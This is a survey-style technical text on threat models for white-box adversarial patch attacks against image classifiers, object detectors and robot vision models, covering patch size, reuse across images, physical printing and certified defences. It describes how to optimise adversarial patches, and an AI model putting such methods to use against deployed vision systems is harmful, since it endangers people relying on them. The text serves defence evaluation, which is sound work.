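# Threat models for white-box adversarial patch attacks: bounded area, reuse across images and physical realisability

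## The attacker, the patch and the three assumptions

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to cause a computer vision model to make a mistake. In the physical version, the attacker prints the patch as a sticker or poster and puts it where a camera will record it. Research on these attacks and defences starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The usual threat model for patches gives the attacker full knowledge of the vision model. It can also include up to three assumptions about the patch: it covers a bounded area, often about five percent of the image; it works on many images; and it still works after being printed and photographed. Papers use the name "patch attack" for different combinations of these assumptions, and a defence that holds under one combination can fail under another.

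### Classifiers, detectors and gradients

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list, such as "banana" or "toaster". Its answer is the label with the highest probability. An object detector returns boxes around the things in the image, each with a label and a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. Both are normally neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted.

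Training uses gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and instead compute how the probability of a wrong answer changes with each pixel of the patch. The attacker can then repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise that probability. HEART's *Overview*, part of the documentation of a software library for testing vision models, describes this as a learning procedure much like training, with a learning rate, a batch size and a loss to monitor.

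An attack on a classifier may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular label. An attack on a detector often aims to make it miss an object. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that lowers the highest object score among all the detector's candidate boxes, so that the detector misses the person carrying the patch.

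### What a white-box attacker knows

The term "white-box" does not distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the model, of any defence around it, and of the image under attack, so a threat model has to specify each one.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box knowledge of the model in two slightly different ways in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2 E2025). The general section on attacker knowledge includes the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). The section on evasion attacks, which act on a finished model, includes only the architecture and parameters. An attacker who has every weight but none of the training data is therefore white-box under the evasion definition but grey-box under the general one. Patch papers mostly follow the evasion definition, since computing gradients requires only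 the architecture and parameters. NIST describes white-box access as a very strong assumption that researchers make to test a system against the worst case, and considers black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers, more practical.

White-box access can also cover only part of a system. *TAPDreamer* (2026) describes a patch attack on vision-based robot controllers. The attacker has the weights and gradients of a publicly released visual encoder, which turns camera images into features, but needs no access to the later components that choose the robot's movements.

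NIST's white-box definition includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of both the model and the defence. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) likewise counts any pre-processing step as part of the known model. In *Jujutsu*, by contrast, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters but not the hold-out set of images that their defence uses. This restricts the attacker only slightly, because the attacker has other images from the same distribution.

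How much the attacker knows about the image depends on the setting. An attacker who uploads a doctored photograph knows every pixel beforehand, but one who glues a poster to a roadside wall can't know what the next car's camera will record. The term "white-box" doesn't cover knowledge of the image, so the threat model addresses it through the assumption that the same patch must work across different images.

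### The patch equation

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $p$ the content of the patch, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch region and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the region the original pixel stays as it was. Inside, the patch pixel replaces it completely, so nothing of the original remains there for the model to use. Papers differ in notation (some set the mask to 0 inside the patch and 1 outside) but the set of attacked images is the same.

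Most earlier work on adversarial images let the attacker alter every pixel, provided that no pixel moved by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, or that some other measure of total change stayed small. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, allowed each pixel to move by at most 10, roughly four percent of an image's brightest value, which averages about 250. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that attacker can change all 50,176 pixels slightly, while a patch attacker limited to five percent of the area can set about 2,509 pixels, a square some 50 pixels on a side, to any value but cannot change the rest.

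Neither set of changed images contains the other, so a defence against small changes across the whole image cannot be assumed to stop patches. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Adversarial Patch*, which introduced the attack in its now standard form. The patch attacker gives up concealment, since anyone can see the sticker. Brown and colleagues reply that many systems run with no human checking each input, and that a person who does notice the patch may mistake it for art.

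The region also has to be contiguous. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* distinguishes the patch attack from a "sparse" attack, in which the attacker also has a fixed pixel budget but can scatter the pixels around the image. It classes the sparse attacker as stronger.

### Expectation over transformation and Brown's objective

Expectation over transformation came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial images of the time often stopped working after a small change of angle or light. Athalye and colleagues' remedy was to choose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$ and to optimise the image for its average effect over them:

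$$\arg\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

Here $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, $d$ measures visible difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts. At each step the algorithm draws some random transformations, applies them, and differentiates through them to estimate the average gradient. For flat images, $T$ contained rescaling, rotation, lightening or darkening, noise and shifts in position. On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with 1,000 classes, a transformed adversarial image received the attacker's label 96.4 percent of the time on average. A 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern was designed the same way was classified as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

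The wider the distribution of transformations an attack must withstand, the larger the change the attacker must make. For example, resisting rotation up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than resisting rotation, shifts and rescaling together.

Brown and colleagues dropped the penalty on visible difference, confined the change to a patch, and averaged over more things:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

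$X$ is a set of training images, $L$ a distribution over locations in the image, and $\hat{y}$ the target label. The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$ to the patch, such as a rotation or scaling, and then pastes it onto $x$ at location $l$. This is the patch equation with the mask determined by $l$ and $t$. In the best-known result, a sticker made a classifier label a photograph of a banana on a table as "toaster".

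All three assumptions sit somewhere in this formula:

- The bounded area is in $A$, which leaves every pixel outside the patch alone. No percentage appears in the objective. It enters through the scales that the designer lets $t$ take.
- Reuse across images is the average over $x$. One $p$ has to serve for all of them, whatever the background.
- Physical realisability is the average over $t$, with random rotations and sizes standing in for what happens between a printer and a camera.

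The average over $l$ is harder to assign to one assumption. Chen and colleagues count random placement as part of making a patch universal. It could also belong with the physical assumption, because a person who puts up a poster does not control where it will appear in the frame.

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) fix one image, run a gradient search for a patch at every possible position on it, and count a success if any position works. They take the best location rather than averaging over locations as Brown and colleagues do, and the resulting patch works only on that image at that position.

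### The assumptions, stated formally

**Localisation bound.** Let the image have $N$ pixels and let $R$ be the set of masks the attacker may use, each one contiguous and covering at most $\alpha N$ pixels, so that $\alpha = 0.05$ for a five percent bound. The images the attacker can produce from $x$ are

$$\mathcal{A}_R(x) = \{(1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p \;:\; m \in R,\ p \text{ any valid pixel values}\}.$$

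Apart from notation, this is the constraint set of Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*. The percentage alone does not determine $R$. *PatchCleanser* mostly takes $R$ to be a single square at any position and gives the defender a conservative estimate of its size, but it also analyses all rectangles of a given area, and pairs of patches. *CertMask* (2025) assumes a rectangle whose dimensions the defender knows. In *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), the defender knows only that the patch is much smaller than the image. All three are "bounded area" threat models, but the defender has a figure for the patch's size only in the first two.

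**Universality.** Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a change universal when it alters the model's label on at least a share $1 - \delta$ of natural images. Carried over to patches, with $f$ the model and $\mu$ the distribution of images, the condition is that a single $p$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\; l \sim L}\big[f(A(p, x, l)) \neq f(x)\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

For a targeted attack, the inequality inside becomes $f(\cdot) = \hat{y}$. Universality is thus a matter of degree, and a claim of universality means little without the value of $\delta$ and a test on images not used in the design. NIST's glossary uses the term "functional attack" for an attack optimised for a set of data in a domain rather than for each data point.

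**Physical realisability.** Write $T^*$ for the real process of making the patch, putting it in a scene, lighting it and photographing it. The patch is realisable to degree $1 - \eta$ if the attack succeeds with at least that probability when $t$ is drawn from $T^*$. Nobody can write $T^*$ down. Athalye and colleagues note that, short of modelling all the physics, they must optimise over a proxy $T$ and then check the result with photographs. Expectation over transformation is a method for meeting this assumption, and success under $T$ is only evidence that a patch meets it. Designers often also restrict $p$ to smooth patterns and to colours a printer can reproduce. *AdvScene* (2026) states the assumption in terms of deployment. The attacker optimises a patch once and attaches it to an object, and the patch then stays fixed while viewpoint, distance and camera pose vary.

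The three assumptions are logically separate, and some attacks satisfy only one or two of them. The patches of McCoyd and colleagues are localised but neither universal nor physical. The perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are universal but spread over the whole image. The turtle is physical, but its pattern covers the entire shell and is specific to that object. Early printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition were localised and physical, but Brown and colleagues note that the attacker had to tailor them to his own face.

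### Transfer across images and transfer across models

"Transferable" is ambiguous in this literature. It can mean that a patch keeps working on new images (cross-image transferability) or that it works on a model other than the one it was designed on (cross-model transfer). The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reserves "universal" for images "as opposed to models", which is the sensible convention.

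A perturbation can work much better on new images than on new networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both for perturbations that change the whole image rather than a patch. One designed on the GoogLeNet network changed the label of 80.8 percent of the images used to design it and 78.9 percent of unseen images, but only between 39 and 46 percent on five other networks. One designed on VGG-19 transferred better, changing at least 53.6 percent of labels on every network, but it was still less effective on the other networks than on VGG-19.

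A white-box attacker designs the patch on the model under attack, which removes the need for cross-model transfer but not for cross-image transfer. Experiments can test both at once. In their black-box condition, Brown and colleagues designed a patch on four networks and tried it on a fifth, always on randomly chosen images. Bagley and colleagues design with full access to one person detector and expect the patch to work on unknown ones. A low success rate in such a test could come from a failure of either kind of transfer. NIST usefully gives cross-model transfer its own section, but that section also describes expectation over transformation, which deals with camera angles and is unrelated to which model the attacker used.

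### How papers combine the assumptions

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) defines its attacks as "localized" and "universal". "Localized" means that the malicious object occupies a small contiguous region, inside which the attacker can change pixels without limit, and "universal" means that the attacker creates the object once and reuses it on different images. The paper regards this combination as useful for building physical attacks, so physical realisability motivates the definition but is not part of it. Chen and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, but with a single patch and a targeted goal. They also state explicitly that the attacker never has the exact input image, only a surrogate dataset from the same distribution.

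McCoyd and colleagues also motivate their work with stickers on road signs. Their formal attacker, though, knows the model completely and can freely set the pixels in a square of limited size anywhere in a digital image. The patch does not have to work on other images or be printed. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, requires both. Its attacker has access to the model's architecture and gradients, designs one patch on a training set, makes it as a physical object and places it on the palm. By default, no defence is present.

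| Work | Input image | Reuse required | Printing required | Knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Motive, and tested | Full |
| Chen and colleagues | Unknown; surrogate data | Yes | Yes, as "robust" | All but the hold-out images |
| McCoyd and colleagues | Known | No | No | Guarantee covers any patch within the size |
| Xiang and colleagues | Known | No | No | Full |
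| *CAAP* | Unknown; training set | Yes | Yes | No defence assumed |

NIST's taxonomy organises attacks differently. Under white-box evasion, it has headings for universal attacks and physically realisable attacks, but none for attacks limited to a bounded area. A reader who uses it to look up patch attacks will find two of their optional properties but not the bounded area, which all the defences in the table rely on.

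### The inclusion argument

Suppose a defended model $D$ gives the correct label $y$ for every image in $\mathcal{A}_R(x)$. Pasting any universal patch whose region is in $R$ onto $x$ produces an image of the form $(1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$. This image belongs to $\mathcal{A}_R(x)$, so $D$ labels it correctly. The same holds for a patch restricted to printable colours, optimised over many camera angles, or designed on another model. Universal patches and printable patches are subsets of all patches within the bound, so a defence that handles every patch within the bound handles them too, however the attacker made the patch. This is why *CertMask* needs no assumption about how the attacker generates the patch, and why Xiang and colleagues require their certification to account for every attacker within the threat model, including one with full knowledge of the defence and its parameters.

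A defence that stops universal patches will not necessarily stop a patch made for a single image. Chou and colleagues detect a patch by pasting the suspicious region into other images and counting how often it misleads the model there, which is a test for universality. They report that evading the detector forces the attacker to weaken the region until it is no longer universal. This hinders an attacker who needs to reuse the patch, but not one who knows the image in advance and only needs the patch to work on that image.

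For a physical patch, the inclusion holds only under two conditions. First, the patch must stay within the area bound in the captured image. Its share of the frame depends on distance, so a sticker that fills 3 percent of the image fills about 12 percent at half the distance. Second, the pixels outside the region must be the same as they would be without the patch. A large bright poster that casts a shadow or shifts the camera's exposure breaks this condition, though perhaps only slightly.

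The argument also weakens when experiments replace proof. In principle an image-specific attacker can never do worse than a universal one. If $s(p, x)$ is 1 when patch $p$ succeeds on image $x$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\max_p \mathbb{E}_x[s(p, x)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_p s(p, x)\big],$$

because the attacker who may choose a fresh patch for each image is free to choose the universal one every time. In practice nobody computes the maximum. Gradient searches get stuck, and HEART warns that an attack can fail merely because the model's gradients carry too little information. So a tester who finds a universal patch beating the image-specific ones, under the same goal and size limit, has learned that the image-specific search was poor. For a defence that claims to handle any bounded patch, the test should contain both.

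### Why reuse cuts both ways

Under the inequality, universality is a handicap because the attacker must commit to a single patch before the image exists, and that patch must overcome whatever is in the scene. Brown and colleagues observe that reliable success in their most demanding setting (an unknown model, a chosen label, and any image and position) requires a much larger patch than an untargeted attack on one known image does. A defender may reasonably treat universality as a restriction on the attacker and exploit it.

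But the same requirement makes the attack worth worrying about outside a laboratory. An image-specific attack needs access to the model and a new optimisation for every picture, whereas a universal patch needs them only once. Brown and colleagues point out that the patch's maker can then put it on the internet for others to print. Those people need neither the model's weights nor the skill to optimise a patch. The maker may not need much data either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500 images, fewer than one per class, to build a whole-image perturbation that changed the label on more than 30 percent of unseen images.

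Physical attacks make some degree of reuse hard to avoid, because even a patch meant for one car on one street will appear in many different frames. Mostly, only attackers working on digital files can do without reuse. They have the image, so they can tailor the patch to it and check the result on their own copy of the model before sending it.

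## Experiments on patch size and the choice of five percent

Five percent is a convention that does not follow from the patch equation. It seems to be popular for two reasons. On 224-pixel square images, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the patch measures a round 50 pixels a side. In several experiments, a reusable patch of about that size also succeeds on nearly all unseen images, while smaller ones fail more often. Both reasons depend on particular networks and attack methods. A test at five percent measures only one point on the curve of success rate against patch size, and that curve changes with the network, the attacker's goal and the position of the patch.

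### Pixels and percentages

Some papers give a patch's size as the length of its side in pixels, others as a share of the image. For a square patch on a 224-pixel square image, the conversion is:

| Side (pixels) | Pixels covered | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 256 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 625 | 1.2% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 8.2% |
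| 128 | 16,384 | 32.7% |

A patch's area grows with the square of its side, so going from 2 to 5 percent of a 224-pixel square image adds only 18 pixels to each side. The percentage also depends on image resolution, so a 50-pixel square patch covers 5 percent of that image but 1.4 percent of a 416-pixel square image.

### The first size experiments

Brown and colleagues measured how often their patch produced the attacker's label at different sizes. They compared four images: a patch designed jointly on five ImageNet networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19), a patch designed and tested on a single network, a black-box patch, and an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control. At each size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 randomly chosen test images. The adversarial patches produced the attacker's label far more often than the toaster picture did, which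 rules out the explanation that the networks were just recognising a toaster.

With 400 images, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way. That is precise enough to show a trend but not to tell whether a patch starts working at a size of 4 percent or 5 percent, and the paper names no threshold. Later papers give very different figures for the method. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) gives 98 to 99 percent targeted success on digital images. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists 20.9 percent with a 64-pixel patch.

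Brown and colleagues also tried a printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party image recognition app for phones. It had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than the sticker in the banana photograph did. They had not optimised the colours for printing and suggest that this may explain part of the loss in effectiveness. Because the app also ran an unknown model, the trial can't show how much of the extra size was due to printing and how much to the change of model.

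At the other extreme, they cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changed one pixel in each 32 by 32 image, 0.1 percent of its pixels, and got most of the images misclassified. That attacker knew the image and accepted any wrong label.

*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reduced the patch to about 2 percent of the pixels and kept it off the main object. The position matters as much as the size, because a patch on top of a banana may succeed partly by hiding the banana, while one in the background has to change the network's prediction with the banana in full view.

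### Chen's lower limit

Chen and colleagues give the most explicit reason for a figure near five percent. They tested Jujutsu with patches covering 5, 6 and 7 percent of the image. For each size, they trained a patch on 2,000 images, pasted it at random positions in separate test images, and counted how often the classifier output the attacker's label. They used four datasets. ImageNet and its ten-class subset ImageNette contain everyday objects, CelebA contains celebrities' faces, and Place365 contains scenes such as patios and restaurants.

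| Dataset | Success at 5% | Success at 6% | Success at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 94.1% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| ImageNette | 98.4% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| CelebA | 83.2% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Place365 | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

They stopped at 7 percent because the attack already succeeded about 99 percent of the time on average, though they ran extra tests at 8 to 10 percent. They did not go below 5 percent because smaller patches no longer worked universally. On CelebA, for example, shrinking the patch from 5 to 4 percent cut the attack success rate by more than 45 percent. They don't say whether this is a drop in percentage points or a relative drop, but either way the smaller patch succeeded on fewer than half the images.

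This finding holds for one face-recognition network and does not establish a general minimum. On Place365 the success rate is flat for patch sizes from 5 to 7 percent, so patches there must stop working at some size below 5 percent, but the paper reports no 4 percent result for that dataset.

The finding also applies only to universal patches. It gives a fair reason to omit 4 percent patches when testing Jujutsu, which looks for patches that also work on other images, but not when testing a defence that claims to stop every patch up to five percent.

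On CelebA, Jujutsu performed worst on the smallest patches, detecting 69 percent of attacked images when the patch covered 5 percent of the image, 95 percent at 6 percent and 99 percent at 7 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the higher attack success of larger patches, since Jujutsu recognises a patch by its ability to mislead the network. Testing only the largest allowed size would have missed the defence's worst result.

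### Size curves from 2025 and 2026

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attacked OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They used white-box access to optimise a single patch over many frames and instructions, then varied its area while keeping the other settings fixed. The attack's success rate was modest for patches covering up to 1 percent of the image, but rose to 77 percent at 2 percent, 99 percent at 5 percent and 100 percent for larger patches. These rates are averages over three random seeds. Results varied most between seeds at around 2 to 3 percent of the image, so a single run in that range could overstate or understate the success rate.

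Their success measure counts every task the robot fails. In the main experiments, the robot failed 23.5 percent of its tasks with no patch and 39.5 percent with an ordinary, non-adversarial patch in view. Some of the 77 percent failure rate at the smaller size is therefore due to causes other than the optimised pattern. Those causes are a much less plausible explanation for the 99 percent at the larger size.

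Attackers who also want the patch to be hard to notice may need more area. *IAP* (2025) reports that such an attack succeeded 72.2 percent of the time at 2 percent coverage and 99.4 percent at 14 percent. A larger area also helps with concealment because the attacker can spread the change more thinly.

Kazoom and colleagues report success with much smaller patches. On a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the success rate was 19.3 percent with an 8-pixel patch, 80.2 percent at 16 pixels, 97.8 percent at 32 and 99.99 percent at 64. If that is right, a patch covering half a percent of the image is usually enough. But the 32-pixel figure matches the one they report for patches placed at the most influential spot in each image, so the curve probably does not describe random positions. The definition of success is also unclear, because the main text counts only the attacker's chosen label and the appendix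 counts any wrong label. The appendix's definition can't apply to the whole test set, because the network mislabels about a quarter of the images without a patch, which is more than the 19.3 percent reported for the 8-pixel patch. These problems make the results weaker evidence than the others.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues attack object detectors using only the scores the detectors return, starting with a small patch and enlarging it when progress stalls. The median patch covered 8.32 percent of the image on YOLOv5 and YOLOS, about nine times the 0.92 percent it covered on Faster R-CNN.

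They also ran the attack with the size fixed:

| Detector | Success at 3.7% | Success at 14.8% | Success with growing patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 48.2% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 66.2% | 79.6% | 89.7% |
| YOLOS | 36.0% | 55.4% | 59.1% |

These patches are image-specific and were made without access to gradients, so the percentages don't compare directly with those for universal white-box patches. The results do show that there is no single size at which patches begin to work. In the two experiments that measured a reusable white-box patch at 5 percent, by Chen and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, success was already close to its maximum in most cases. Five percent therefore seems comfortably larger than the smallest size at which attacks work.

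### The same area in different places

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) built PatchMap, a benchmark for studying a patch's position separately from its content. They pasted ten ready-made universal patches, unrotated, into ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, on a grid of positions two pixels apart and with sides of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. They tested a standard ResNet-50 and counted an attack as successful if the patch changed the label of an image that the network had classified correctly without it.

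In a second experiment they compared three quick ways of choosing a position. One was random and one used the best of four preset offsets from the centre. The third used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as object or background, to put the patch where it covered the most object. None of them needs the attacked model's gradients. For the patch that targets the label "plate", the results on ResNet-50 were:

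| Position | 50-pixel patch (5.0%) | 25-pixel patch (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four preset offsets | 32% | 15% |
| Random | 39% | 19% |
| Guided by segmentation | 46% | 21% |
| Best position found for each image | 84% | 79% |

The pattern and area are the same within each column, yet at 5 percent of the image the success rate ranges from 32 to 84 percent. The 25-pixel patch in its best position succeeded about twice as often as the 50-pixel patch in a random one. Even for the 10-pixel patch, there was a successful position on 69 percent of images.

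The bottom row describes a much stronger attacker than the other three, one who has the image beforehand and can try thousands of positions on it. All ten patches are adversarial, so the benchmark has no plain grey square to show how often covering part of the image would by itself change the label. The full design calls for about 19 billion placements, but the first release holds about 100 million predictions, so it is unclear how much of the grid the best-position figures are based on. Kimhi and colleagues also describe a 10-pixel patch as covering barely 2 percent of the image, when it covers 0.2 percent, so a result quoted from the paper for "2 percent patches" may come from a much smaller patch.

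Kazoom and colleagues found an even wider spread across positions. With a 64-pixel patch on ResNet-50, they report success rates of 8.7 percent at random positions, 50.5 percent at the centre, and almost 100 percent at the spot marked on a heat map as most important for the target label.

Random placement at a fixed area is a fair model of a poster, but it is too easy a test for a defence that is said to handle a patch anywhere in the image. Such a defence should be tested with a search over positions, like the one in the formal attack of McCoyd and colleagues.

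### Sizes in use

Work on certified defences, whose robustness is proved rather than only measured, often uses patches covering about 2 percent of the image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives its main ImageNet result for a 2 percent patch region. *MRCert* (2026) uses square patches with sides of 16 and 32 pixels on 224 × 224 images, which cover about 0.5 and 2 percent of the area.

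*Concept-Based Masking* reports robust accuracy for patches covering 1, 2 and 3 percent of the image. The experiment includes only images on which the attack had already succeeded, so the undefended network necessarily scores zero at all three sizes. Those zeros therefore don't show that a 1 percent patch always works. The defence recovered 94.4 percent of the images at 1 percent coverage and 95.9 percent at 3 percent, while the recovery rate of PatchCleanser, the comparison method, fell from 92.2 to 90.3 percent.

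At the large end of the range, Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet with patches covering about 25 percent of the image, about 50 times the area of the smaller of *MRCert*'s two patch sizes. All of these papers describe their attacks as patches despite this difference in size.

The sizes may partly reflect what suits each kind of defence. Raising the bound can only make a proof harder, so researchers working on certified defences have a reason to prefer small patches. Large patches tend to be easier to detect for defences that look for an unusually influential region, as they were for Jujutsu on CelebA. A detector tested at 7 percent has therefore not necessarily passed a harder test than a certified defence tested at 2 percent.

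### The reasons for a bound

McCoyd and colleagues observe that stickers on road signs are common, don't stop people from understanding the signs, and aren't removed in a hurry. This is a good argument for some limit on patch size, so that the object stays visible. If a patch covers the entire sign, a person can't read it either, and "stop" is no longer clearly the answer the network should give.

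The argument does not justify a limit of five percent, though, or any other fixed share of the image. A 50-pixel patch can completely hide a bird 45 pixels across, while a patch covering a quarter of the image may leave a bus beside it in plain view. *LaVAN* requires the patch to stay off the main object, which directly keeps the label correct, whereas an area limit does so only on average. PatchMap's segmentation rule aims the patch at the object, so some of the successes may come from hiding it. If the patch hides the object completely, no defence can guarantee the correct label, although the surroundings may allow a correct guess.

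*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* justifies limiting the number of pixels an attacker controls because a physical object fills only part of the view. This is true of most stickers most of the time, but the share of the view that a sticker fills changes with distance, so this argument doesn't give a single number for the limit.

Chen chose the patch size so that the patch would work on unseen images. This requirement sets a minimum size for an attack worth testing, but it can't set the maximum size that a defence should withstand. The minimum depends on how well the attacker optimises the patch, so a better attack could lower it without any change to the network.

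The need for comparable results is probably the best argument for agreeing on one patch size and keeping to it. Two defences are hard to rank if one was tested at 2 percent and the other at 7 percent, and almost any shared figure would help.

To compare two results, however, a reader needs the image resolution, the patch shape, the rule for choosing positions and the attacker's goal as well as the percentage of the image covered. An 80-pixel square is 3.7 percent of the image in the experiments of MohajerAnsari and colleagues but would be 12.8 percent of a 224-pixel image. Five percent of a 224-pixel image can also be a strip 11 pixels high that runs the full width, which a defence that slides a 50-pixel square mask across the image could not cover with a single mask. Shape may matter less for some methods, since *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* reports that robustness carried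 over well between patch shapes.

### Frame, crop or object

A percentage also needs a denominator. Take a camera that records 1920 by 1080 pixels with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. The frame has 2,073,600 pixels, so five percent is 103,680 pixels, a square about 322 pixels on a side. At distance $Z$ the camera sees a strip of the world $2Z\tan 30^\circ$ wide. A sticker that faces the camera and fills five percent of the frame therefore has a width of

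$$s = \frac{322}{1920} \times 2Z\tan 30^\circ \approx 0.194\,Z.$$

At 5 metres that is 0.97 metres, and at 10 metres it is 1.94 metres.

Now suppose the system first finds a road sign, crops the image to it, and passes only the crop to the classifier. If the sign is a square 0.75 metres wide, a square sticker covering five percent of it is $0.75 \times \sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.17$ metres wide. This width does not depend on the camera's distance, because the sign and the sticker shrink together in the image.

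At 5 metres the sign fills about 3 percent of the frame, so a bound of five percent of the frame would let the attacker cover it completely. The 0.17-metre sticker takes up just 0.15 percent of the frame. A defence proved for patches up to 2 percent of its input would cover that sticker if it ran on the full image, but not if it ran on the crop.

After cropping, the sticker covers the same share of the image at any distance, but the camera still records less of its detail from farther away. At 20 metres the sticker is about 14 pixels wide in the original frame. Enlarging the crop to 224 pixels stretches the sticker to 50 pixels without restoring the fine pattern that the camera did not record. A digital experiment that pastes a sharp 50-pixel patch into the enlarged crop therefore gives the attacker detail that a real camera would have lost.

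Even converting the frame to the network's input can change the patch's share of the image. If the software keeps only the central 1080 by 1080 pixels, a 322-pixel patch inside that square grows from 5 to 8.9 percent of the image. If it squeezes the full frame into a square, the share stays at 5 percent but the patch becomes a tall rectangle, about 38 by 67 pixels on a 224-pixel input.

Work on hiding people from detectors often measures patch size relative to the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the side of a square patch to a constant times the diagonal of the box around the person. With a constant of 0.2, the patch covers 8 percent of a square box but 13 percent of a box three times as tall as it is wide, and its share of the frame depends on how close the person is to the camera. The experiment enlarged the patch but kept its resolution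 at 300 by 300 pixels, so that the attacker had the same number of values to optimise at every size. FNC, a defence that does not depend on a particular patch size, no longer gave any protection as the patch grew.

FNC runs without an estimate of patch size, but it still fails above some size, and a claim about it has to give that size relative to the person. For the road sign at 5 metres, "five percent" allows a sticker nearly a metre wide or one about as long as a hand, depending on whether it is a share of the frame, the crop or the object, so the figure means little unless the paper specifies which.

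## What can be proved from a bound on patch size

If a threat model limits patch size, a defender can sometimes prove that no patch within the limit will change the model's answer on a given image. Certified defences rely on such proofs. The proofs assume only the localisation bound, so by the inclusion argument they also cover universal and printed patches that stay within it.

The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of labelled test images on which the defender can prove a correct answer for every allowed patch. It can understate the true worst-case accuracy, because a proof can fail on an image that no allowed patch would cause the model to misclassify. Accuracy measured under attack can overstate it, because the attack may not find the worst patch. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* explains that the true figure lies between the two.

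### Interval bound propagation

That paper gave the first certificate against patches, in 2020, with a method called interval bound propagation. The method carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Fix the patch at one position. Every pixel inside it could be anything from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its actual value. If the inputs to a layer lie within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$, unit by unit, and the layer computes $Wv + b$ from its input $v$, then its outputs lie in the range

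$$Wc + b \;\pm\; |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. At the last layer, the defender compares the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for each other label. If the correct label still wins, no patch at that position can change the answer. The defender repeats this for every position and needs all of them to pass.

The ranges are wider than they should be because the method ignores how the units' values are related. If two units copy the same patch pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. Training can make the ranges tighter, but it reduces ordinary accuracy. The number of patch positions is also a problem. A patch of side $p$ has $(n - p + 1)^2$ positions on an image of side $n$, which is 784 for a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel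 image but 30,625 for a 50-pixel patch on a 224-pixel one.

Xiang and colleagues list the method's certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, as 51.9 percent for patches covering 0.4 percent of the image and 30.8 percent for patches covering 2.4 percent. Its accuracy on unattacked images (clean accuracy) was 65.8 and 47.8 percent respectively, compared with about 98 percent for undefended networks. They describe the method as computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

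Most of the defences that followed used networks in which each internal feature depends on a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. The best of them certified 26.0 percent of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, and classified only 54.6 percent of clean images correctly. PatchCleanser alters the image instead of the network, so it works with any classifier.

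### Double masking

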